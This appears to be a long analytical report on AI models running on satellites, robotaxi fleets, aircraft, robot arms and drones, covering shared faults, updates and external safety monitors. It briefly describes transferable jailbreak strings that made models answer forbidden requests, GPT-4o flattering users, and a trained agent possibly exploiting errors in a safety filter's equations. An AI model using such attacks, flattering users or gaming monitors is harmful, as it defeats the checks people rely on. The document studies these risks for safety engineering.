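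Redundant computation can correct errors caused by radiation. The computer performs a calculation three times and takes the majority result. If radiation corrupts each run independently once in 1,000 times, at least two runs will be wrong about three times in a million. This takes three times the energy, which few small satellites can spare for a large model. Voting cannot correct the model's own mistakes, since all three runs would make them.

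A watchdog is a timer that the main program has to reset at regular intervals. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and reboots the computer, but a model that keeps producing wrong answers on schedule won't trigger a reboot.

A satellite's last resort is safe mode, in which it switches off all nonessential systems, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. An onboard AI computer is usually among the first things to lose power. Safe mode protects the satellite well because a satellite stays in orbit without doing anything. If a model fails, the operator therefore normally loses some observations but not the spacecraft, provided the model does not control anything essential.

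### What has run in orbit

The best-documented demonstration of a vision-language model in orbit took place on 16 April 2026 aboard YAM-9, a satellite Loft Orbital had launched the previous autumn. *NAVI-Orbital* (Delfa Victoria, John and Herson, 2026) describes software that gave new camera images to Gemma 3, which classified and described each scene and answered operators' follow-up questions. Operators could ask for something in plain English, such as the infrastructure around railway hubs.

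The paper's 88.16% accuracy comes from a ground test in which the model sorted 7,960 existing images into categories such as beach and residential area. In orbit, it had processed only two live captures when ScienceAlert's *This AI satellite can identify what it sees from space* appeared, far too few to estimate its accuracy there. Nobody had adapted the model to YAM-9's camera. Prithvi's trouble with Kanyini's images is a good reason not to assume that the 88% will hold in orbit, although a general model that has seen many kinds of picture may cope better.

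| Demonstration | Where the model ran | What it processed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi, 2025 | International Space Station | Test scenes uploaded from Earth | Ran reliably, according to its team |
| Boeing's prototype, January 2026 | Space-grade hardware, no reported flight | Spacecraft data | Summaries and alerts; no accuracy figure |
| NAVI-Orbital, April 2026 | YAM-9 | Two live captures | Descriptions; 88.16% accuracy on the ground only |
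| Clustergate-2, by 29 April 2026 | Vigoride 7 | An image of the Earth | One caption |
| Satlyt's Gemma 3 1B | A satellite | Software errors and logs | Two test reports shortened by about 65% |
| OrbitWeaver, 2026 | Two satellites | Earth images | Resumed work over 72 hours |

Satlyt's model shortened one error report by 64%, from 1,319 bytes to 469, but that saves less than a second even over a very slow link of 9,600 bits per second. The model is more likely to save the engineer time, if its diagnosis is correct. Boeing also wants its prototype to diagnose faults when no ground station is in reach.

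Several of these teams claim a first, but most of the claims are true only with their qualifiers. A neural network discarded cloudy images aboard the European satellite Φ-sat-1 long before any of them. Fernholz (2026) therefore goes too far in *A satellite just learned to find things on its own* by describing YAM-9 as the first Earth observation satellite to find what it was looking for without analysts on the ground. Du and colleagues note that another satellite, CogniSAT-6, had already run more than 20 onboard applications, including flood detection.

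Prithvi has a good claim to be the first geospatial foundation model (a general model for images of the Earth) in orbit. NASA says the team demonstrated it aboard two orbiting platforms, Kanyini and the space station, but Du and colleagues' paper supports only the space station demonstration. A technical fault prevented the test on Kanyini, so the team used a copy of its hardware on the ground. NASA's count is therefore wrong unless a later run on Kanyini succeeded. The camera on the space station had also failed, so the team had to upload the images.

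In August 2024, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton announced a language model aboard the International Space Station, and in December 2025 the company Starcloud said its satellite was running Gemma. GGBA's *DPhi Space runs first AI language model aboard an orbiting satellite* (2026) nevertheless describes the language model on Clustergate-2, a shared computer that the Swiss company DPhi Space runs in orbit, as the first aboard a satellite.

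It is less clear who first ran a vision-language model in orbit. Clustergate-2 launched in late March 2026, and DPhi Space announced its captioned image on 29 April, but GGBA's account gives no date for the run, which may have come before or after NAVI-Orbital's on 16 April. NAVI-Orbital has the earliest dated run on record, and the paper claims to be first only to its team's knowledge. That caution is sensible because Kepler Communications, which operates the largest group of graphics processors in space, refused to tell Fernholz whether anyone had run such models on the satellites it launched in January.

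### Images that nobody on the ground sees

If an onboard model deletes an image, nobody on the ground can check whether it should have. Suppose a satellite takes 10,000 images a day and 20 of them show a wildfire. Its model correctly flags 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags 100 others. The operator receives the 118 flagged images and can easily count the false alarms. The two missed wildfire images are among the 9,882 the satellite deleted, so the operator can't count them.

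The satellite could send down a random sample of the images it rejected, but the sample would probably contain none of the missed fires. If two fires are among 9,900 rejected images, a sample of 300 has only about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. When a sample that size contains no fires, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% of the rejects, or 99 missed fires, which is too loose to be useful on a day that had 20 fires in all. Operators can do better by sampling images that the model was unsure about, keeping small previews, or comparing its results with those of another satellite that saw the same area. Keeping rejected images on board for a few weeks also helps, because operators can check them if a fire is later reported in the news.

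There is a strong argument for letting an onboard model choose which images a satellite sends down. If the link carries only a tenth of the images, the rest are lost either way, and a decent model will choose better than a fixed schedule. But a model may drop the same kind of image every time, such as small fires under thin smoke, whereas a schedule drops images regardless of what they show. Du and colleagues discovered how badly their cloud detector handled Kanyini's images because they had those images on the ground. If the detector had already been deleting "cloudy" scenes in orbit, it would have removed much of the evidence of its errors.

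Instructing a satellite in plain English removes another check, the revalidation of its onboard software. Previously, teaching a satellite to recognise something new meant writing commands, revalidating the software and sending up a new version. With NAVI-Orbital, an operator edits a prompt instead. This is faster and lets more people direct the satellite, but a poorly worded prompt can change what the satellite reports, a problem that revalidation might have caught. The researchers had not tested hostile prompts, and they present their work as evidence of feasibility, not robustness.

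Loft Orbital and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have scheduled demonstrations from June 2026, with more satellites in 2027 and 2028, in which one observation can prompt another without ground intervention. One stated aim is to remove humans from the processing loop so that warnings of fires and floods arrive sooner. If the system missed a fire in one image, the satellites would also not take the follow-up pictures that might have revealed the mistake.

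### Collision avoidance

Collision avoidance software fires thrusters, whereas choosing images only affects information. Traditionally, an analyst receives a warning that two objects may pass close to each other, calculates a manoeuvre and sends it to the satellite. SpaceX's Starlink satellites instead use the tracking data they receive to determine automatically when to move. SpaceX reported 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres to the US communications regulator for the six months to the end of May 2025. That is about 790 a day, which analysts could hardly plan by hand.

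These manoeuvres are weak evidence that a language model could safely steer a satellite. The central decision is whether a calculated collision probability exceeds a threshold, and an engineer can repeat the calculation afterwards. SpaceX also sets its threshold at about 3 in 10 million, while the industry custom is 1 in 10,000. If all 144,404 approaches had carried a risk of 3 in 10 million, ignoring every one would have caused about 0.04 collisions on average. The real figure would be higher because some approaches were more dangerous, but a single mistaken decision would still seldom cause a collision.

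Coordination is harder to automate. If two satellites manoeuvre without exchanging plans, they can move into each other's path. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite after the estimated risk of a collision rose. SpaceX said a bug in its paging system had prevented its operator from seeing the later messages about the risk. Both satellites had working thrusters, but their operators were not in contact. An unannounced manoeuvre can also look suspicious to a rival's military.

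### Data centres in orbit

Customers on Earth supply the input to an orbital data centre, so it does not need a camera. Google's prototype for Project Suncatcher, launched on 1 October 2026, carries four TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses in its data centres. The team sent a prompt to the onboard Gemma 4 model as the satellite passed over a ground station, and received the answer, a haiku, as it flew over Svalbard in Norway. The attraction of running the model in orbit is solar power. Doing so saves little bandwidth, because a prompt and its answer take up very little of the link.

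This is hosted deployment with the server in space. Google operates the satellite, the chips and the model, so it has a host's usual powers, at least while it has a link to the satellite. The satellite has the same physical limits as others. Stanciuc reports that the prototype generates up to one kilowatt and can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes, whereas a single rack of AI servers on the ground can draw more than 100 kilowatts. Nobody can replace a chip that fails in orbit. If the chips withstand the heat and radiation, Google plans to launch two satellites in 2027 and test laser links between satellites.

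Other computers in orbit are harder to classify. DPhi Space lets customers load their own software onto Clustergate-2, much as they would on a rented server on the ground. If a customer loads an open model, the model's developer has as little control as in Boeing's case, but DPhi Space can still switch off the computer.

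## One model in many machines: shared faults and repair

A satellite computer that runs one model three times and takes the majority answer will still repeat the model's mistakes. Separate machines that run copies of one model have the same weakness, because a situation that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables many machines at once because they share a part, a model or a service.

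In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of one vehicle fails per day, whether the failures are unrelated or all have the same cause. But with a shared cause, many vehicles fail on the same day and none fail on most other days.

| | Unrelated failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a failure | About 37% | 99.9% |
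| Days with ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Likely worst day in ten years | 6 failures | 1,000 failures |

A city can easily tow one stalled car. But if 1,000 cars stalled, 20 tow trucks clearing two cars an hour each would need 25 hours, and the trucks would be stuck in the traffic those cars caused.

Most real fleets have both kinds of failure. In reliability engineering, the beta factor is the share of a part's failures that also affect its copies, and even a small one can make a backup much less effective. In the aviation example, two independent channels fail together about once in ten billion hours. If 1% of each channel's failures also affect the other, they fail together about once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often.

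Shared causes are also harder to find by testing. A year with 1,000 vehicles provides 365,000 vehicle-days of evidence about ordinary failures, but only 365 days on which a fleet-wide fault could have appeared, and a larger fleet would not raise that number. A fault that occurs on one day in 1,000 has a 69% chance of not appearing all year.

### Fleets that stopped together

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can proceed. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service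 about an hour later.

The driving software handled most junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the cars shared a queue for human help, and delays can grow quickly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If staff answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive each minute, the backlog after an hour is 120, and the next car waits twelve minutes.

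Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. It also reports 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. That percentage gives little idea of the harm, because at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself.

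Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a blackout area, so that cars there need less confirmation. These changes should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake might produce a different kind of surge. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve when remote staff handle each car separately.

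In a later and larger failure, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported that some stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the robotaxis, though Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported no injuries.

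The cause of the outage is still uncertain. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes it to a fault in the cloud system. Carscoops, which puts the number of cars at around 200, cites an unnamed source who said Baidu's engineers had sent a command telling cars to stop and collect data. As of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

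Both accounts support the argument in Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) that centralised cloud systems make robotaxis prone to mass shutdowns. If the unnamed source is right, the remote stop worked, and the mistake was sending it to so many moving cars at once. An onboard driving model offers little protection when every car also takes commands from one central service. Passenger support may have failed too. 凤凰网科技 describes a passenger whose emergency calls from the car were cut off and who phoned more than 20 times before anyone answered.

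Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan about four months later. China had meanwhile stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, which also held back companies whose cars had not failed.

A regulator can have a good reason to stop a whole fleet after one crash. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped with a pedestrian underneath it, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. Only one car had dragged anyone, but the others had the same software and might have done the same after a similar crash. Suspending that car alone, as a regulator might suspend one human driver, would have left the software running in hundreds of others.

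### The same mistake in thousands of cars

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six recalls of Waymo's fleet. The three most recent each covered more than 3,000 cars.

| Fault | Cars recalled | First event in the recall report | Last car received new software | Similar events afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | December 2025, January and March 2026 |
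| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Fix still in development in May | Atlanta, later in 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software update dated 20 August 2025 introduced the school bus fault. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. This change interacted with existing features meant to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

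Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last car's update. Installing the update took only twelve days. Waymo spent most of the remaining time noticing that such events had become more common, finding the cause and testing a fix.

The illegal passings continued after the update. The Austin school district reported five more in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November cars may not have had the update yet, but the December car should have had it.

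On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff a query about whether the bus's signals were active. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal investigators at the NTSB, says that an agent wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so people make this mistake too. A fix to the driving software could not have corrected the agent's answer.

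The construction-zone fault looks even more like a common-cause failure. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven that drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events and updated every car in June. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three cars again drove into a construction zone on 5 November. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo says the recent construction-zone encounters in California involved no injuries or collisions.

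Waymo restricted its cars' use of flood-prone roads long before it could repair the software. An empty car had detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (Waymo, 2026) says that Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood. However, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Engadget, 2026) reports that another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and that cars blocked flooded streets in San Francisco in November. Waymo paused its Bay Area service again the following week before more storms arrived, according to *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Pausing service in heavy rain is a crude remedy, but it protects the whole fleet and needs no new software.

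### How a correction reaches the machine

A developer can correct a hosted model once for everyone. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later, and users didn't have to install anything. Embedded models take longer to correct.

| Where the model runs | How a correction arrives | What can delay it |
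|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The developer replaces the model or changes its filters | Diagnosis and testing |
| Vehicle fleet | Each vehicle downloads an over-the-air update | Staged release, vehicles that are offline |
| Satellite | The operator uploads it while a ground station is in reach | Short passes, slow uplink |
| Classified network | The operator brings in a new copy and installs it | Security checks, testing and renewed approval |

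Companies often release vehicle updates in stages because a faulty update can cause the same failure in every vehicle that receives it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million Windows machines by then. Many kept crashing before they could download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. Sending the file to a small group first would probably have limited the damage to that group.

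File size matters most when updating a model on a satellite. With four seven-minute passes a day and an uplink of one megabit per second, sending even the 4-bit version of Gemma 3n to each satellite would take about nine days. A bad upload can also break the connection needed to undo it. NASA lost the Viking 1 lander on Mars in 1982 after a faulty command overwrote the data that aimed its antenna.

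On a classified network, security officials may have to approve a significant change to a model before the operator can use it. Replacing the model entirely, as in the Pentagon's replacement of Claude, means testing and approving a different one. Until the change or replacement is approved, the operator has to keep using a model with a known fault, restrict its use or do without it.

Correcting a shared fault also requires a list of the affected machines. Waymo owns all its cars and knows which software each one runs, so it didn't have to notify any owners. The developer of an open model has no such list. If the developer of the model that Boeing adapted for spacecraft found a dangerous fault in it, the developer could publish a warning but could not install a correction or check whether anyone else had.

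### The case for leaving a model alone

The school bus fault is a good argument against frequent updates, since the cars behaved better around school buses before the August release. A frozen onboard model keeps the weights its operator tested. Its record stays relevant, because each hour of use adds evidence about the same model.

Hosted customers can often request a specific version of a model that won't be updated, but the service around it may still change. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described how faults in its infrastructure had made some of Claude's answers worse. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different use, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An engineer who had tested a machine against that service in July could have seen different results in late August, even though Anthropic had not intended to change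 the model.

A hosted service can also fail for every customer at once, as Fable 5 did when Anthropic disabled it under a government order. If a network link goes down, every machine using it loses access to the model even though the servers still work. An onboard model keeps running in both cases, which is a strong reason to use one in a vehicle or a weapon.

But freezing a model also preserves its faults, and the conditions it operates in can still change. The risk is greatest in war. An enemy who captures one drone can test camouflage and decoys against its model for weeks, and whatever fools it will probably fool other drones running the same model. Frequent updates would limit how long these tricks work, but drones at the front are among the hardest machines to update and retest. Freezing the model for a year is much easier to justify for a satellite that sorts images of farmland.

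Operators can combine the two approaches by freezing a model between tested releases and keeping the previous version ready to restore. This works only if someone detects the new fault, which took weeks in the school bus case even though Waymo monitored its cars closely.

### Whether different models fail differently

An operator could divide a fleet between two models. Suppose half of the 1,000 vehicles run each model, and each model has a fault that stops all its vehicles on one day in 1,000. The average is still one stopped vehicle a day. But if the faults are unrelated, the operator loses 500 vehicles on about two days in 1,000, and all 1,000 on about one day in a million. The operator also has to test two models, and evidence about each builds up half as fast. A second driving model would not have helped in San Francisco if all the cars had still used the same queue for remote staff.

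The faults may also be related. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people separately wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Most versions were very reliable, but in a million tests, two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were hard, and different programmers made mistakes on them.

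Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. The results are also weak evidence of how often two driving models would misread the same row of cones.

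Deliberate attacks can also carry over between models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open models to find text strings that made those models answer forbidden requests. The same strings worked on GPT-3.5 in almost nine out of ten attempts, but on Claude 2 in only about one in fifty. An enemy may therefore be able to prepare an attack without a copy of the target's model, though success varies widely between models.

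Using different systems can still be worthwhile. Airbus gave its A320 airliner two types of flight-control computer with different processors and separately developed software. The benefit depends on how often the second system fails when the first one does. If two models each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. If the second also fails in 10% of the first one's failures, they fail together once in 10,000 uses. That is a tenth of the failure rate of one model alone, but 100 times the rate if failures were independent.

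## Safety limits enforced outside the model

A second AI model makes a weak backup if it repeats the first one's mistakes. A much simpler program can do better at one narrow job, which is keeping the machine away from states that engineers have defined as dangerous. This is called run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a loop that the machine repeats continually:

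1. The main controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes an action, such as a steering angle.
2. A monitor uses sensor readings and equations of motion to predict the state the action would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether a backup controller could still keep the machine within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over with a manoeuvre that engineers have already tested, such as full braking.

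The third step is necessary because obeying a limit now does not guarantee obeying it a second later. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour and two feet away has not hit it yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor therefore has to act at the edge of the safe set, which is the set of states from which the backup can still prevent a violation.

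The monitor needs no information about how the main controller works, so engineers can verify the monitor and backup once and keep them when the developer replaces the model. This makes updates less risky for the hazards that the monitor and backup cover. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the main controller must still be reasonably good. If a car's backup brakes every few seconds, the car may avoid collisions but be impractical for everyday travel.

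A hosted service's classifiers also sit outside the model, but they estimate what a text means and are sometimes wrong. A monitor compares measured quantities with fixed limits, so engineers can often prove what it will do if the sensors and equations are accurate.

### Why the brakes cannot wait for a server

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the edge of the safe set is easy to calculate. If *t* is the delay between sensing the obstacle and braking, a car at speed *v* covers *vt* before it starts to slow down. Braking at a constant rate *a* then takes another v²/(2a). The sensors must therefore see at least this far:

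**d = vt + v²/(2a)**

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 33 metres. A half-second delay before braking adds 10 metres, and a two-second delay adds 40.

| Delay before braking | Sensor range needed at 72 km/h | Highest safe speed if the sensors see 50 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 43 metres | 78 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 73 metres | 55 km/h |
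| 4.9 seconds, Astra's median in *DrivingBench* | 131 metres | 32 km/h |

The monitor must be designed for poor conditions and the longest possible delay. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the vehicle needs 77 metres to stop even with the half-second delay. A mobile link can fail altogether, so its delay has no upper limit, and no sensor range is enough if the brakes wait for a command from a distant server.

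The program that brakes has to run in the car. A remote model can still choose the destination, the route or the next waypoint, because a car that can stop by itself will only have to wait if those instructions arrive late. NASA's Perseverance rover worked this way, receiving waypoints from Earth and avoiding obstacles with its onboard software. In *DrivingBench*, the onboard backup was the safety driver.

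Some machines need fast onboard control even when nothing is in the way. An F-16 fighter is deliberately unstable in pitch, which makes it more agile, so its computers have to correct it many times a second. A remote model could set an F-16's course but could not make those corrections.

### Automatic recovery from a dive

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

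Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital terrain map, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop it. The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow during a standard recovery, which is a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. If that path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, the system carries out the recovery and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

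Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers' first requirement was to do no harm, followed by not interfering and then preventing collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one said that a single false recovery would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that an alert pilot would not mind a recovery that began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

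AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the collision avoidance system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The two counts probably date from different times. AFRL also says that flying into the ground causes 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities. Both organisations helped build the system, but the saves are good evidence because the aircraft records each recovery.

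The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) depends on accurate sensor data. A faulty attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The designers therefore made automatic recovery switch off whenever a system it relies on fails, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

### Machine-learning pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. Its safety system dates from the late 1990s, long before engineers installed machine learning on the aircraft. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board.

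Machine-learning agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, on 12 test flights. An official told AFRL that the safety trips were key to testing quickly, because engineers could update an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. Over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Few airworthiness authorities would accept that pace of change if the aircraft's safety depended on the agents.

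The last of these tests included dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, which leaves a safety pilot little time to react.

In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Kohler does not report how often the automatic trips disengaged it, which would reveal more about the agents. Even 21 flights without an accident would only show, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate was below about 13% per flight. The case for safety therefore relies mainly on the older system of trips and the safety pilots who back it up.

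A safety trip ends the test, but other methods intervene more gently. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mixed the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control. In September 2024 the team tested this on the X-62A over five flights and 14 test scenarios, in which a human pilot was told to try to break the limits. The aircraft stayed inside its geofence (a boundary set by coordinates) and within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet.

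The aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because it responded in a more complicated way than the equations assumed. It also bounced up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A proof of safety applies to the equations, so engineers need a margin for how the real aircraft differs from them.

No AI flew in those 14 tests, but the filter treats commands from a pilot and an AI the same way. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter that supervised a neural network flying a simulated X-62. An agent trained over millions of simulated flights is a harder test than a pilot pushing at a limit for ten minutes, because training may lead the agent to exploit any errors in the equations that help it win.

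More recent flights have given AI harder tasks. In April 2026 an agent on the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). In July, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying a modified standard F-16, whose pilot can switch between human and AI control. Both aircraft carried people who could take over, so these flights are weak evidence about a jet with nobody on board.

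### Robot arms with a filter

Researchers now apply the same method to robots controlled by vision-language models. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to π0.5, an earlier model from the company behind π*0.6. The filter uses camera or other sensor data to calculate the distance from each obstacle to the arm and anything it is holding. If the model proposes an unsafe movement, the filter substitutes the nearest safe one.

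On SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles, π0.5 avoided collisions 23.1% of the time without the filter and 91.2% with it. The robot also completed more tasks with the filter, and the model did not need retraining. The team also ran the filter on a real arm while obstacles moved and people interfered.

But the robot still collided 8.8% of the time, far too often for a heavy machine working next to people. Perception errors may cause some of these collisions, since a filter cannot keep the arm away from an obstacle that the sensors missed or put in the wrong place.

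Corrections can also make the model perform worse. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter can push a robot into situations unlike its training demonstrations. After being steered around a box, for instance, the arm may approach a cup from an angle the demonstrations didn't include. The paper's remedy is to train on more varied demonstrations. A developer can add a filter without retraining the model, but still has to test the two together.

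### Area limits, time limits and lost links

An area limit confines a weapon's search or attack to set coordinates, and a time limit ends it after a set period. Both suit run-time assurance because a weapon can measure its position and the time. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the X-62A team tested whether agents respected weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire.

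A fixed-wing drone cannot stop at a boundary, so its backup manoeuvre has to be a turn. At 50 metres per second and a bank angle of 45 degrees, the turn has a radius of about 255 metres. If the drone takes one second to respond, the monitor must command the turn at least 305 metres before the boundary. Navigation errors require a further margin. If jamming puts the drone's estimated position 500 metres off, it could cross the boundary while its estimated position is still inside.

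Area and time limits also give the model fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a drone's vision model wrongly selects one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it sees, and the errors are independent. A drone that sees 400 civilian vehicles has a 33% chance of selecting at least one of them. If tighter limits reduce the number to 20, the chance falls to 2%, though the model is no more accurate.

The operator also has to decide in advance what the weapon does if it loses its radio link.

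| Behaviour after losing the link | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The operator keeps the drone | An enemy can send drones home by jamming them |
| Circle and wait | The link may come back | The drone uses up fuel and is easier to shoot down |
| Land or disarm | The attack ends | The enemy may capture the drone |
| Continue the attack | Jamming does not stop the mission | Nobody can call it off |

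The problem of losing control of a weapon is older than drones. A 1907 treaty required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them.

A backup is safe only if it leaves the system in a safe state. A spacecraft in safe mode can wait in orbit for instructions, but when Baidu's robotaxis stopped on elevated roads in Wuhan, other vehicles ran into some of them. Every option in the table could endanger someone if an armed drone used it over a battlefield.

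### What a monitor cannot measure

Run-time assurance requires engineers to express danger in measurable quantities. Hobbs and colleagues write each limit as an inequality. For example, the distance between two aircraft minus 30 metres must never fall below zero. Limits on speed, altitude and time remaining take the same form.

Sensor readings alone do not establish whether a person is a lawful target. A man carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a hunter or a soldier trying to surrender, depending on his role and intentions. Proportionality, a rule in the laws of war, requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the attack's military advantage, which no sensor measures.

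Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy a rocket launcher in a square ten kilometres across, between two and three in the afternoon. At 2.20 its vision model mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for the launcher, and the drone destroys the lorry two kilometres inside the boundary. The monitor does not intervene, because the drone's position, altitude, speed and the time are all within limits and its link is working. A larger model on a server might have recognised the lorry, but if it had made the same mistake, the monitor would not have stopped the strike either.

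Civilian machines have this problem too. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so a monitor that checked only speed and distance might have missed the violations.

An engineer could require the vision model to be at least 95% confident in its identification of a lorry before the drone attacks it. That confidence can be measured, but it only describes the model's output, and the model can misidentify a lorry with high confidence.

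*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions filters that enforce "semantic" limits on robot arms. Such a limit might forbid carrying a glass of water over a laptop. A model first has to recognise the laptop. Once the robot has located it, the filter can keep the glass away by geometry alone, but if the model mistakes the laptop for a tray, the filter cannot correct the mistake.

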